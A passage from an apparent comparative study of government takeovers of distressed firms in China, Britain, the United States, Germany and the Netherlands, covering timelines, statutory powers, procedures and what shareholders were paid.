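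The ministry had reason to stress the urgency of that threat in court, because it had acted without giving Rosneft's parent companies a hearing. Still, the judges accepted its account after hearing evidence over several days. The ministry may also have feared retaliation. Rosneft Deutschland had warned of Russian countermeasures, and the refinery at Schwedt, which supplies much of north-eastern Germany, was built to process Russian crude.

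The German state has never taken ownership of Rosneft Deutschland. It left the shares with Rosneft to avoid expropriation and possible lawsuits, according to UNN's *EU to allow Berlin long-term control over Rosneft's German assets*. The ministry extended the original six-month trusteeship six times, according to Rosneft Deutschland's notices (2022). The indefinite trusteeship that replaced it in February 2026 rests on a change to the foreign trade law, according to Volksstimme's *Treuhandverwaltung für Rosneft Deutschland verlängert*.

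### British Steel and Nexperia

On 27 March 2025, British Steel, which belonged to the Chinese group Jingye, began consulting its workers about closing its two blast furnaces at Scunthorpe. Ministers said Jingye was not buying enough raw materials to keep them running. A blast furnace that cools down is very difficult to restart, so the government had little time to act.

The prime minister recalled Parliament on Friday 11 April. The next day, 16 days after the closure plan, both houses passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025, and it became law that evening. The Act let the government direct how the company used its steelmaking plant and step in itself if the company disobeyed. These powers come close to operating control, although the Act transferred no shares.

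On 30 September 2025, the Dutch economics minister used the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law, to gain a veto over the chipmaker Nexperia, with the power to block or reverse company decisions for up to a year. He was worried that Nexperia's Chinese owner, Wingtech, would move technology and production capacity out of Europe.

The minister did not gain the power to run Nexperia. A day after his order, an Amsterdam court suspended the company's chief executive at the request of other managers, and later put nearly all the shares under an independent administrator. The government did not announce the order until 12 October. It suspended the order on 19 November, after China had restricted exports of Nexperia's chips and car makers had begun to run short of them.

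### All the cases on two clocks

The table compares the time from crisis to control with the time from decision to control. It gives a range where the record shows only the month of an event.

| Company | Takeover power | Crisis to control | Decision to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anbang | Standing | 259 days from the chairman's detention | Uncertain: from under a day to 11 days or more |
| Baoshang Bank | Standing | Under a day from the announcement; 723–753 days from the task force | Unknown |
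| Nine Tomorrow Group firms | Standing | Under a day from the announcement; 1,143–1,173 days from the task force | Unknown |
| HNA | None known | Control doubtful; 10 days from urgent meeting to working group | Unknown |
| AIG | None specific; conditions attached to a loan | 6 days | 2 days |
| Northern Rock | Enacted for the case | 161 days | 5 days |
| Gazprom Germania | Standing | 3 days from Gazprom's announcement | Exact date unknown; at most 3 days |
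| Rosneft Deutschland | Enacted during the crisis | 169–199 days | 2 days |
| British Steel | Enacted for the case | 16 days from the closure plan | 1 day |
| Nexperia | Standing, but only a veto | No operating control | No operating control |

### Why some takeovers were faster

The takeovers differed in speed mostly because some governments took longer to decide than others. Every Western government that gained control did so within five days of its decision, whether or not it already had a law to use. The dates of the Chinese decisions are missing, but the Chinese authorities also took control on the day they announced each takeover.

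The longest delays came from trying milder measures first. Britain hoped for a private buyer for Northern Rock, and the Chinese authorities let the Tomorrow Group try to save Baoshang and sell its other financial firms. Germany tried a letter of comfort at Rosneft Deutschland. These attempts were often reasonable, since a takeover makes the state responsible for a company's losses and can provoke its owner. The US government also sought a private rescue of AIG but had to give up after four days because the company was about to run out of money.

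The best explanation for a fast takeover therefore seems to be a deadline that the government cannot move. AIG needed cash by Tuesday night, and the furnaces at Scunthorpe needed raw materials. Even the slow German case fits, because the ministry acted once it feared that capital was about to leave. Northern Rock had no such deadline after the Bank of England began lending to it. The sample is small, though, and officials have an incentive to say they had no choice.

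Having a standing power to take over companies appears to matter less. Parliament passed the Northern Rock law in three days and the British Steel law in one, so lacking such a power delayed Britain very little once ministers had decided to act. Germany had its new power over energy companies for four months before using it.

But this probably understates the value of a standing power. Ministers may put off a decision if they first have to get a controversial law through parliament, which may account for some of Britain's five months. Britain is also unusually good at passing emergency laws, because the government normally has a majority in the House of Commons. In autumn 2008, the US Congress took about two weeks to pass the main bank bailout law, and the House of Representatives voted down the first version. If the Fed had needed a new law to rescue AIG, the rescue would have come too late.

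The effect of the political system is harder to judge. China's takeovers do not look faster overall, and by the longer count they include the slowest in the table. This may be partly because China can avoid the kind of deadline that forces other governments to act. Baoshang stayed open for about a year and a half after it stopped publishing its accounts, while the run on Northern Rock began within a day of the news that it needed help.

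If so, the slow Chinese cases are poor evidence of how Beijing would behave under time pressure. The closest test is HNA, which was running out of cash. Hainan province took ten days, longer than the US government took with AIG but less time than Britain took with British Steel.

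## The legal powers used and the procedure they required

Officials in China, Britain and Germany could take over a company by order, without the owner's consent and, at least in an emergency, without hearing the owner first. The Federal Reserve had no such power over AIG. It could only offer a loan with conditions, so it needed the agreement of AIG's directors.

The Western legal powers were worded about as loosely as the Chinese ones. But the Chinese laws capped a takeover at two years, while the British and American laws used in 2008 set no time limit.

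### China's power over insurers

Article 144 of China's Insurance Law lets the insurance regulator take over an insurer whose solvency, or ability to pay what it owes, is seriously inadequate. It also allows a takeover if the insurer has broken the law in a way that harms the public interest and has seriously endangered, or may seriously endanger, its solvency. The regulator, then CIRC, took over Anbang for illegal conduct, so it only had to find that the conduct harmed the public interest and might seriously endanger Anbang's solvency. That is much easier than showing that such a large group could not pay its debts.

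Article 145 lets the regulator decide who sits on the takeover team and how the team works, provided it announces both. The law does not list what the team may do, but CIRC's announcement gave it the functions of Anbang's shareholders' meeting and boards. Because the law was this open, the regulator needed no separate power to leave the sale of ordinary policies to Anbang's existing staff or, two years later, to hand the daily running of Tian'an to another insurer.

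The regulator also sets the length of the takeover. Under Article 146, it can extend the first term without asking a court or another agency, but the total cannot exceed two years. If the insurer has recovered by then, the regulator ends the takeover. If the insurer is insolvent, the regulator can ask a court to reorganise or liquidate it.

The two-year limit did not protect Anbang's old owners, because they had lost nearly all of the company long before it expired.

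China's Insurance Law does not require the regulator to hear the owner before a takeover. The law provides milder remedies, such as ordering an insurer to correct its conduct by a deadline, but the regulator can skip them. The takeover power now belongs to the National Financial Regulatory Administration (NFRA), which licenses insurers and monitors their solvency, according to Skadden's *The Standard Formula* (2025).

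### The banking laws used at Baoshang

The Commercial Banks Law gives the banking regulator a similar takeover power, which it can use when a bank has suffered, or may suffer, a credit crisis that seriously affects depositors. The regulator must publish a decision that names the bank, the reasons, the body that will run it and the length of the takeover. That body has the power to manage the bank from the day the decision takes effect. The regulator picks that date and needs no court order, which helps explain why China's last step is so quick.

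The duty to give reasons is light. At Baoshang, the authorities cited serious credit risks and the need to protect customers, but did not publish the evidence. In May 2020 they extended the one-year term by six months, which kept the total within the two-year limit that also applies to banks.

The law gives the takeover power to the banking regulator, but a central bank official led the Baoshang team. This was probably lawful, because the regulator can choose the body that runs the bank. The legal basis for China Construction Bank's role in daily operations is less clear. The takeover articles of the Commercial Banks Law do not mention handing a bank's operations to a competitor, though they do not forbid it.

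A separate law, the Banking Supervision Law, lets the regulator remove an owner or a manager without a takeover. According to Zheng, Ying and colleagues, lawyers who compared the current text with a proposed revision, the regulator first orders a bank that has broken the rules of prudent operation to correct the problem by a deadline. If the bank misses the deadline, or its conduct seriously endangers its soundness or its customers, the regulator can stop dividends, restrict asset transfers, replace directors or order the controlling shareholder to sell. The head of the regulator or of its provincial office must approve these measures. The regulator must lift them within three days of completing an inspection that the bank passes.

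A takeover lets the regulator require directors, managers and other employees to keep working as it instructs, so a small team can run a large bank. With the approval of its head, the regulator can also ask the judicial authorities to freeze the property of the managers responsible, and have the border authorities stop them from leaving the country if their departure would cause significant loss to national interests.

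Regulators needed several of these laws to seize nine Tomorrow Group firms in July 2020. They took over the four insurers under Article 144 of the Insurance Law and the two trust companies under the Banking Supervision Law. The Securities Law separately allows takeovers of brokerages that operate illegally or run into major risks, if this seriously harms the market or investors. The legal tests differed, but none required a hearing or a court order, so the regulators could act against all nine firms on the same day.

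### Working groups without a clear legal basis

The 31 officials who ran Anbang from February 2018 were a takeover team under the Insurance Law, though English-language reports called them a working group. The teams CIRC sent in June 2017 had weaker legal powers, which let them inspect the company but not make its investment decisions.

CIRC had a lawful way to supervise Anbang's managers more closely. If an insurer misses a deadline to correct its conduct, the regulator can appoint a "rectification" team to supervise its managers. The regulator must announce the decision, the reasons for it, the team's members and the term. CIRC is not known to have announced a rectification at Anbang. If it was making the major decisions before the takeover, as the anonymous sources claimed, it was doing so without using either the rectification or the takeover procedure.

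CIRC may still have acted lawfully. A regulator can give advice, and managers whose chairman has just been taken into custody are likely to follow it. The managers may have had a legal right to refuse, but refusing would have been reckless.

The working group at HNA had no statutory takeover powers, because the laws described above cover financial institutions and HNA was an airline and property conglomerate. Gu Gang and Ren Qinghua got their powers from their posts as directors and executives of HNA. The company's governing bodies could grant those posts and, in theory, take them away, so the province's legal control depended on HNA's consent.

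The province could have gone to court instead. Under Article 24 of China's Enterprise Bankruptcy Law, a court can appoint a group of officials as administrator of an insolvent company, which gives them clear authority over its business and property. But bankruptcy also gives creditors a formal say and makes the company's failure public. A working group avoids both, which probably made it attractive in February 2020, when Hainan still hoped to keep HNA out of bankruptcy. HNA entered a court-run reorganisation in early 2021.

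### China's unfinished financial laws

China has been trying to combine its scattered takeover powers in a single Financial Stability Law. The legislature first considered a draft in December 2022 and published a second in June 2024, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *China's forthcoming financial stability law*. The firm reported that market participants expected a final version by the end of 2024, but the legislature did not pass one.

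Part of the reason may be that the government started work on a broader Financial Law, which absorbed some of the draft. This led to speculation that the legislature would drop the Financial Stability Law. In April 2026, a spokesperson for the legislature's legal affairs commission said it still planned to produce both laws, according to Caixin Global's *China to Advance Dual Financial Laws This Year* (2026).

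The Financial Law is further along. The legislature considered a second draft in the first week of November 2026 and published it for comment on 6 November (Caixin, *金融法二审稿亮相*, 2026). *金融法草案二次审议稿* (李, 2026) lists the drafts on that session's agenda, and the Financial Stability Law is not among them. The legislature had therefore apparently not adopted the Financial Stability Law by early November, and the older laws used at Anbang and Baoshang were still the relevant ones.

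The 2024 draft of China's Financial Stability Law would apply to almost every kind of licensed financial company. Regulators could order a takeover when circumstances threatened both a firm's continued operation and order in the financial markets, and they would have to announce the decision. This test seems stricter than the one in current laws, which require only that a crisis be possible, but it may not restrain regulators much because they would still judge whether a firm met it.

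The draft would also make a takeover easier to carry out. Many financial contracts let the other side terminate early if a company gets into trouble, and a takeover announcement can lead many counterparties to do so at once. The draft would let regulators suspend these rights for up to 48 hours, although Norton Rose Fulbright noted that the draft did not define which contracts the suspension covered. The draft also lists "custody" as a separate measure, which would presumably give clearer legal backing to arrangements like the one at Baoshang, where another bank ran daily operations.

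Creditors and others with a stake in the company would gain a right to object if they received less than they would have in a bankruptcy. They would have to take their objection to the regulators, who would assess the shortfall themselves, so the officials who ordered the takeover could be judging complaints about it.

A draft revision of China's Banking Supervision Law, dated December 2025, would give regulators more power over bank owners. Under the current law, regulators can seek exit bans and property freezes only during a takeover, restructuring or liquidation, and only against directors, managers and other staff directly responsible. As Zheng and colleagues pointed out, the draft would let regulators seek these measures as soon as a bank faced "major risks", and also against shareholders and people who control a bank behind the scenes if officials suspect them of breaking the law.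 Regulators could then act against someone in Xiao Jianhua's position well before a takeover.

A second draft, discussed in August 2026, would go further by letting regulators transfer shares compulsorily, make a company under takeover bring its overseas assets home and require other companies in the same group to support it, according to CCPIT's *Quality, effectiveness of financial services in focus* (2026). Regulators can already order a controlling shareholder to sell, but the shareholder has to cooperate. A compulsory transfer would presumably make that cooperation unnecessary. The power over overseas assets would have been useful at Anbang, which owned hotels in the United States, although a Chinese regulator's order would not bind an American court.

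Under the same draft, the national regulator would take the lead on failing banks that operate nationwide, while provinces would handle small and medium-sized local ones. Inner Mongolia might then be responsible for a bank like Baoshang. This could slow a takeover, because provincial officials may be closer to a local bank and its owners, and less willing to admit it has failed. The national regulator would still guide the provinces and move cases forward.

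### Why AIG's directors had to agree

The US government rescued AIG under section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which in 2008 allowed the Federal Reserve to authorise loans to any person, partnership or corporation in "unusual and exigent circumstances". At least five governors had to vote for the loan, and only five were in office, so any one of them could have blocked it. The lending reserve bank also needed evidence that the borrower could not get adequate credit elsewhere, and it had to be satisfied with the collateral.

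The law did not define "unusual and exigent", which made it about as loose a test for using public money as anything in Chinese law. The Fed did not have to give AIG's shareholders a hearing, and it could set the length of the loan and attach restrictions.

But section 13(3) did not let the Fed dismiss a chief executive, appoint a director or issue a company's shares. Under American company law, those decisions belonged to AIG's directors or, in some cases, its shareholders. The government could get these changes only by making them conditions of the loan and persuading the directors to accept. The directors could issue preferred shares without a vote by the ordinary shareholders, which would have delayed the deal. The central question in the later Starr lawsuit was whether the Fed could lawfully demand shares in return for a loan.

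Other American officials had takeover powers, but none could seize AIG's parent company. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, could seize a failed bank, and state regulators could seize the insurance subsidiaries in their own states. If the directors had refused the loan, AIG would probably have filed for bankruptcy that night, and a judge would have overseen the case.

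The US government had used a much stronger power earlier the same month. On 6 September 2008, the Federal Housing Finance Agency took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that backed much of America's mortgage market. A law passed that July let the agency appoint itself conservator and assume the powers of the shareholders, directors and managers. This is very close to a Chinese regulatory takeover, except that the American law had no two-year limit. American law therefore does not generally forbid such takeovers. The government needed AIG's consent because Congress had not given it a similar power over that kind of company.

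Congress restricted section 13(3) in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act. The Federal Reserve can now use it only for programmes open to a broad group of borrowers, and only with the Treasury Secretary's approval. It cannot lend to save a single company from bankruptcy, so it could not repeat the AIG loan.

In exchange, the Act created a power to seize a failing financial company whose collapse would threaten financial stability. The Treasury Secretary decides whether to use it after consulting the president and receiving recommendations from the Federal Reserve and usually the FDIC. If the company's directors object, the Treasury must ask a federal court in Washington for approval. If the court does not rule within 24 hours, the takeover goes ahead automatically. The FDIC must then wind up the company, normally within three years. Under this law, AIG's directors could have delayed a takeover by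 about a day, but their objection alone could not have prevented it.

### Britain's law for Northern Rock and its replacement

The Banking (Special Provisions) Act 2008 covered any bank or building society authorised to take deposits in Britain. The Treasury could use the Act if it believed there would otherwise be a serious threat to the stability of the financial system. It could also act to protect the public interest where it had already given a bank financial assistance to maintain that stability. Northern Rock had received such assistance, so the Treasury easily met this second condition.

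The Act let the Treasury transfer a bank's shor business by order. Shareholders had no right to a hearing beforehand, and the debate in Parliament gave opponents only a brief chance to object publicly. The Treasury could use this power for only one year, but it could keep Northern Rock for as long as it liked.

Just as the 2008 power ran out, the Banking Act 2009 replaced this law with a permanent system that set more detailed tests. The regulator must find that a bank is failing or likely to fail, and the authorities must conclude that nothing else is reasonably likely to fix the problem in time. They can then sell the bank to a private buyer, move its business to a temporary "bridge bank" or, if there is a serious threat to financial stability, put it into public ownership. The Treasury decides whether to nationalise and must first consult the Bank of England and the regulators. The law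 still does not require anyone to consult the shareholders.

On a Friday night in March 2023, the Bank of England announced that it planned to put the British arm of Silicon Valley Bank into insolvency. By Monday morning, it had instead used the Act to sell the company to HSBC for £1. The buyer was private, so this was not a state takeover, but the authorities could have nationalised a bank under the Act just as quickly.

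Section 75 of the 2009 Act also gives the Treasury unusual freedom to amend other laws by order, even retrospectively, so that it can use its powers over a failing bank effectively. Parliament normally has to approve such an order first, but in an urgent case it can do so afterwards.

British Steel was outside this system because it was not a bank. The 2025 Act, which has no expiry date, allowed the business secretary to intervene where steelmaking equipment was at risk of falling out of use and keeping it running was in the public interest.

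### Germany's six-month trusteeship

Section 17 of Germany's Energy Security Act lets the economics ministry put a company under trusteeship if it operates critical energy infrastructure. The ministry has to show a concrete danger that the company will fail to do its part in supplying energy and thereby threaten the country's supply. A concrete danger is one that officials can support with facts about the particular case. This test is more demanding than those in the Chinese laws, although it still requires a prediction.

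The trustee can exercise the owner's voting rights and appoint, dismiss and instruct managers. A trusteeship lasts up to six months, and the ministry can renew it any number of times, for up to six months each time. The Act also allows a more drastic measure, expropriation with compensation.

Germany is the only one of the four countries where the owner normally has a right to a hearing before the order. Its general law on administrative procedure entitles anyone whose rights an official decision would affect to comment first. Officials can skip the hearing if they need to act immediately, as the ministry did with Rosneft. This left Rosneft in a position similar to that of Anbang's shareholders. The main difference was that the ministry later had to justify the urgency to judges.

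Gazprom Germania's first trusteeship was based on a different law, the Foreign Trade and Payments Act. Section 6 lets the ministry intervene in an individual case to avert a danger to, among other things, Germany's security interests. Such an order also lapses after six months unless the government puts it into a regulation. The ministry's order of 4 April 2022 ran until the end of September. In June, the ministry placed the trusteeship under the newly amended Energy Security Act, which allowed renewals.

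### The open-ended trusteeship of February 2026

The last six-month order for Rosneft Deutschland was due to expire on 10 March 2026. UNN reported that the repeated deadlines had created uncertainty, especially for the Schwedt refinery. Suppliers and lenders could not be sure who would control the company six months later.

The immediate reason for the change was a European sanctions package from July 2025. According to Volksstimme, European subsidiaries of sanctioned Russian companies would have come under the sanctions unless they were placed in a trusteeship under public law. Many firms would then have been unable to do business with Rosneft Deutschland, which has about 13 per cent of Germany's oil refining capacity.

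In February 2026, Germany added section 6a to the Foreign Trade and Payments Act, and the government used it to order a new trusteeship over Rosneft's German subsidiaries before the old one expired. The government said the order would secure supplies, especially to Berlin and Brandenburg, and keep the subsidiaries from falling under the sanctions once the old trusteeship ended, according to wallstreet-online's *Regierung ordnet Treuhandverwaltung über Rosneft-Töchter neu an* (2026).

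The European Commission had to clear the new arrangement under its merger rules, presumably because an indefinite trusteeship amounts to a lasting change of control. It found no competition problem. A Commission spokesperson said that the shareholders would have no voting rights while the trusteeship lasted, so Rosneft has lost the use of its votes indefinitely.

The new law makes the company more predictable for its business partners but puts its owner, Rosneft, in a weaker position. Under the old law, the trusteeship ended unless the ministry decided every six months that the danger still existed. Now it continues by default, and Rosneft has to persuade the ministry or a court to end it.

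### The powers compared

The table shows the powers as they stood when the governments used them, along with the permanent systems Britain and the United States adopted later.

| Power | Who decides | What officials must show | Is the owner heard first? | What the state may do | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: Insurance Law, Article 144 | Insurance regulator | Seriously inadequate solvency, or illegal conduct that may seriously endanger it | No requirement | Replace the governing bodies | Two years at most |
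| China: Commercial Banks Law | Banking regulator | An actual or possible credit crisis that seriously affects depositors | No requirement | Run the bank through a body it chooses | Two years at most |
| China: working group at HNA | Province, with the company's agreement | No known legal test | The company agreed | Whatever the company allows | No limit |
| US: section 13(3), as used for AIG | Five Federal Reserve governors | Unusual and exigent circumstances; no adequate credit elsewhere | Directors had to agree | Lend, with conditions | As the Fed and the borrower agree |
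| US: Dodd-Frank Act | Treasury Secretary | A failing financial company that threatens financial stability | Directors can object; a court then has 24 hours | Wind up the company | Normally three years |
| Britain: 2008 Act | Treasury | A serious threat to financial stability, or a public interest after state aid | No requirement | Transfer the shares or the business | Power lasted a year; ownership has no limit |
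| Britain: Banking Act 2009 | Regulator, Bank of England and Treasury | A failing bank with no other likely solution; nationalisation also needs a threat to stability or earlier state aid | No requirement | Sell, transfer or nationalise the bank | No limit on public ownership |
| Germany: Energy Security Act, section 17 | Economics ministry | A concrete danger to a company's energy tasks and to supply | Normally, but not in urgent cases | Vote the shares and replace managers | Six months, renewable |
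| Germany: Foreign Trade and Payments Act, section 6a | Federal government | Reasons given: energy supply and the effect of sanctions | Normally, but not in urgent cases | Exercise the owner's rights | No end date |

### Chinese discretion and Western legality

Chinese regulators had a published law for each of the three clear takeovers, while the Federal Reserve had to improvise with a lending power and Britain had to pass a new law. The statutes therefore do not support a sharp contrast between Chinese officials who can do as they please and Western ones who have to follow the law. Each government judged for itself whether the emergency met the legal test, and the tests were so broad that a company in serious trouble would nearly always have met them.

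The Western governments generally gave fuller reasons than Chinese regulators, who can satisfy the law with a sentence or two. British ministers had to defend the nationalisation of Northern Rock in Parliament, and the German ministry had to set out the facts behind its order. From October 2008, the Federal Reserve also had to send Congress a justification within seven days of using section 13(3). The lighter Chinese requirement makes a takeover easier to prepare in secret but probably doesn't save much time.

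Time limits did little to restrain governments in China or Germany. The Chinese cap left regulators enough time to move a company's business to a successor, and Germany replaced its six-month limit when the renewals became a nuisance. However, the German limit did require the ministry to review the case twice a year, and the government had to go through parliament to remove it.

Owners in the West were also better able to take their objections to someone other than the officials who had acted against them. Rosneft's parent companies and a large AIG shareholder both obtained trials. Under China's draft Financial Stability Law, by contrast, people who thought they had lost money would complain to the regulator.

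The biggest difference may be how much the Chinese state can do without using its takeover laws, as at Anbang before February 2018. A Western government would have found it very hard to hold a chief executive for months before charging him, or to run a company through inspectors.

Western governments also use informal pressure. Like HNA, AIG accepted a new boss whom officials had no legal power to impose. The AIG deal was set out in a signed contract that shareholders could read and challenge, but the terms on which Hainan helped HNA are still not public.

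## What shareholders were paid

Most owners received nothing for the companies they lost. In Britain and the United States, this followed from a rule that compensation covers only what the owner lost compared with what would have happened without a state rescue. On that basis, shares in a company that would have collapsed are worth little or nothing, even if the state later profits from them. Anbang's private shareholders apparently also got nothing, but there is no known valuation to explain why.

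| Company | What happened to the shares | What the old owners received | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Rock | Passed to the Treasury | Nothing | Published by an independent valuer |
| AIG | Owners kept them, but they fell to about a fifth of the company | No payment; the shares survived | A judge's estimate, years later |
| Gazprom Germania | Reduced to zero | No known payment | None known |
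| Rosneft Deutschland | Still belong to Rosneft, which cannot vote them | No payment | None needed so far |
| Anbang | A state-run fund took 98.23 per cent | No known payment to private holders | None known |
| Baoshang Bank | Worthless in bankruptcy | Nothing | Court figures for what remained of the bank |
| Nine Tomorrow Group firms | Unclear for most | No known payment | None known |

### Measuring the owner's loss

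In a 1910 case about land that Boston had taken for a street, the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that compensation depends on what the owner lost, not on what the taker gained. American courts still follow this rule, according to an American Bankruptcy Institute commentary on the AIG lawsuit.

When a state rescues a company and takes its shares, the rule comes down to a short formula:

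compensation = max(0, A − D)

A is what the company's assets would have been worth without state support, and D is what the company owed. The formula subtracts D because creditors are paid before shareholders. The result cannot fall below zero because shareholders can normally lose only what they invested. This no-rescue valuation excludes the state's later profit.

The main argument for the rule is that much of a rescued company's value comes from public money. If shareholders could claim that value, taxpayers would be paying them for having owned a company that failed, and the owners of other banks would have less reason to avoid risky business. The main argument against it is that even good assets sell cheaply in a panic, so a state that values a company then can turn a temporary cash shortage into a permanent loss for the owners.

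The result depends heavily on what the valuer assumes about the sale of the assets. Suppose a bank has £10 billion in cash and £90 billion in mortgages, and owes £96 billion to depositors and lenders.

Suppose first that the bank can stay in business. Its borrowers repay their mortgages over many years, nearly all of them in full, so £90 billion is a reasonable value for the loans. The shareholders' stake is then £100 billion minus £96 billion, or £4 billion.

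Now suppose the bank has to repay everyone at once. It must sell all its mortgages within days, and buyers who know this offer 85 pence in the pound. The mortgages raise £76.5 billion, which brings the total with cash to £86.5 billion. That is £9.5 billion less than the bank owes, so the shareholders get nothing.

The borrowers and their mortgages are the same in both versions. Any discount above about 4.4 per cent on the mortgages would have wiped out the shareholders, because they had only £4 billion against the £90 billion the bank had to sell. Most banks have similarly little shareholders' money relative to their assets. Shareholders in a company with plenty of cash and few debts would do much better under the same formula, even in a forced sale.

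### Northern Rock's nil valuation

Northern Rock was much like the invented bank. Its balance sheet for February 2008 showed assets of £106.3 billion and debts of £104.7 billion, which left £1.6 billion for the shareholders. The debts included about £25.3 billion in loans from the Bank of England.

The Banking (Special Provisions) Act 2008 required the valuer to assume that the Bank of England and the Treasury had withdrawn all their financial assistance and would provide no more, apart from the Bank of England's ordinary market lending. The Treasury's compensation order also required the valuer to assume that Northern Rock could not continue as a going concern and was in administration, an insolvency procedure in which an outsider runs a company mainly for its creditors. The Act allowed these two additional assumptions but did not require them.

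The Treasury appointed Andrew Caldwell as independent valuer in September 2008, after a competitive tender. According to the Upper Tribunal, which heard the shareholders' appeal, he assumed that Northern Rock had repaid the Bank just before nationalisation and worked out what it would have had to sell to do so. Cash and government bonds covered £2.3 billion. The rest had to come from selling mortgages with a book value of £27.1 billion, which he thought would fetch 85 per cent of that. The sale would have lost £4.1 billion and turned the £1.6 billion surplus into a deficit of £2.4 billion.

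Caldwell then assumed that an administrator would wind down the remaining business until the end of 2013. By then the deficit would have grown to £5.7 billion, partly because creditors would have been entitled to £7 billion in interest. He valued the shares at nil in March 2010 and confirmed this in October after a review.

Harbinger Capital Partners, which had held an interest in £277 million of Northern Rock's preference shares, argued that Caldwell had misread the Act and that the assistance was "withdrawn" once the Bank demanded its money back, even if Northern Rock had not yet paid. Harbinger said an administrator could then have sold the mortgages over about five years for close to their full value. The proceeds would have repaid every creditor, including the Bank, covered the preference shares in full and left a little for ordinary shareholders. Harbinger also pointed out that nobody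 could have sold £27 billion of mortgages in a day.

The tribunal thought that the Bank waiting five years would itself have been public support, which the valuation was supposed to exclude. The one-day sale didn't have to be realistic because it was only a way of setting the price. Harbinger's accounting expert accepted that a quick sale would require a discount and did not dispute 15 per cent. A smaller discount would probably not have helped shareholders much, since on the February figures any discount above about 6.6 per cent would have used up the whole surplus.

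The tribunal was probably right about the Act. But Caldwell's independence was limited, because although he could choose the numbers, he had to use prescribed assumptions that largely determined the result. The Treasury, which would have had to pay any compensation, wrote two of those assumptions.

The two private bids for the bank also suggest that its shares were worth very little without public help. One came from a consortium led by Virgin and the other from the bank's own managers, and both depended on continued public subsidy. If the £1.6 billion surplus had been easy to realise, someone might have offered to buy the bank without a subsidy.

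According to the law firm CMS, the High Court had already found that even zero would be fair compensation if the valuation assumptions were appropriate, and that shareholders had no right to value created by public support. The Treasury had published the assumptions a month before nationalisation. Two investment funds, SRM and RAB, bought many more shares after that, so the terms are unlikely to have surprised them. The court had more sympathy for people who had held their shares for years, but the scheme treated them the same way as the funds.

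### AIG's diluted shareholders

The US government diluted AIG's shareholders rather than buying them out. It had AIG issue new shares carrying 79.9 per cent of the company, so someone who had owned 1 per cent of AIG was left with about 0.2 per cent.

The old shareholders received no payment for this, but they kept their shares. After later changes to the rescue, the government's stake peaked at 92 per cent, according to CNN Money's *Treasury sells remaining AIG shares* (2012), so other investors held about 8 per cent. At $32.50 a share, the price of the government's final sale in December 2012, that 8 per cent would have been worth $4 billion to $5 billion. Some of it belonged to people who had bought shares after the crisis.

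The government did much better, recovering the $182.3 billion that the Treasury and the Federal Reserve had committed and making another $22.7 billion, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Receives Payment From Its Final Sale of AIG Common Stock*. In a separate account, the Treasury attributes $17.7 billion of the gain to the Federal Reserve and $5 billion to itself.

Part of the $22.7 billion was a return on the government's own money, so the figure is not the value taken from the old shareholders. The trial judge, Thomas Wheeler, described it as revenue from selling the disputed shares, but the Treasury presented it as the return on the whole rescue, which included loans as well as shares.

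Starr International, the AIG shareholder led by the insurer's former chief executive Hank Greenberg, sought at least $25 billion in damages for shareholders. It got nothing, according to Insurance Journal's *Greenberg Will Appeal AIG Bailout Case Win Over Lack of Damages*. Judge Thomas Wheeler thought the government had treated AIG more harshly than other institutions for no good reason. But he found that shareholders would most likely have lost everything in a bankruptcy, so they could not show a loss.

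The failed attempts at a private rescue are strong evidence that AIG would have gone bankrupt. The American Bankruptcy Institute's commentator, whose firm had advised AIG, generally criticized the government's seizures of shares but agreed with Wheeler that AIG's shares would have been worthless without the government's help.

Shareholders can still object to the comparison with bankruptcy. Wheeler ruled that the Federal Reserve could lend to AIG but could not lawfully demand shares in return, though the appeal judges later threw out that ruling. If he was right, it seems fairer to compare what shareholders kept with what they would have kept under the same loan without the demand for shares. By that measure, they lost about four-fifths of a company that survived. But the Federal Reserve had no duty to lend to AIG on any terms, and it might well have refused a deal that left all the profit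 to the shareholders.

The no-rescue rule also protects a government less once the emergency is over. In August 2012, the US Treasury changed its deal with the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to make them pay it nearly all their net worth as dividends. Both companies were profitable by then, so the commentator thought the government could not use the AIG argument against their shareholders, and would owe a very large sum if the change amounted to a taking of property.

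### Gazprom and Rosneft

A trusteeship lets the German government take control of a company without setting a price for it. It also spares Germany the cost of buying Rosneft's subsidiaries, and the government could in principle return control if relations with Russia improved. Rosneft's shares in the subsidiaries are worth much less to it while it cannot vote them.

Gazprom lost its shares in Gazprom Germania as well as its votes. When Germany nationalised the company in November 2022, the economics ministry reduced the existing share capital to zero and a federal holding company put in new capital. Germany is not known to have paid Gazprom anything.

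Paying nothing was probably defensible if the company was valued as though there had been no rescue, since it depended on public money by then. Germany was already running the company when the losses mounted, which could be an argument for paying something, but Russia had cut off the gas, and state-controlled Gazprom had already tried to give the company away.

Rosneft would have a stronger claim to payment if Germany expropriated its subsidiaries. The Energy Security Act provides for compensation, and the German constitution allows expropriation only under a law that sets the kind and extent of compensation. The amount must reflect a fair balance between the public's interests and the owner's.

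The hard part would be deciding what the shares would have been worth without the trusteeship. Germany could point to Rosneft Deutschland's own warning of insolvency in March 2022 and argue that they would have been worth little. Rosneft could reply that the refineries were sound and that only the political reaction to the war had made the company hard to run.

If the trustee sold the subsidiaries to a private buyer instead, Rosneft would presumably claim the proceeds but might not be able to collect them while sanctions lasted. The price could also be low, because few companies would want to buy refineries whose former owner might challenge the sale.

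### How Anbang's shares changed hands

The China Insurance Security Fund put 60.8 billion yuan into Anbang in April 2018, but the company's registered capital stayed at 61.9 billion yuan (Pan, 2018, *Bailout Fund Injects $9.66 Billion Into Anbang*). The new capital must have replaced nearly all of the old, because adding it to the old would have almost doubled the total.

Li reported that the regulator had revoked its approval for earlier capital injections by some shareholders, citing illegal fundraising and forged documents. This explains how the old stakes could disappear without a purchase, since the regulator may have treated the shares as never properly paid for.

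Two state-owned shareholders fared differently and seem to have kept almost exactly the stakes they had before. In late 2014 the carmaker SAIC held 1.2 per cent of Anbang and the oil company Sinopec 0.5 per cent, according to Caixin's *A Maze of Capital Leads to Anbang's Aggressive Expansion* (2017). Wang's *Anbang Now More Than 98%-Owned by Insurance Bailout Fund* (2018) reports that after the injection the two companies held all the shares that the fund did not, which came to 1.77 per cent.

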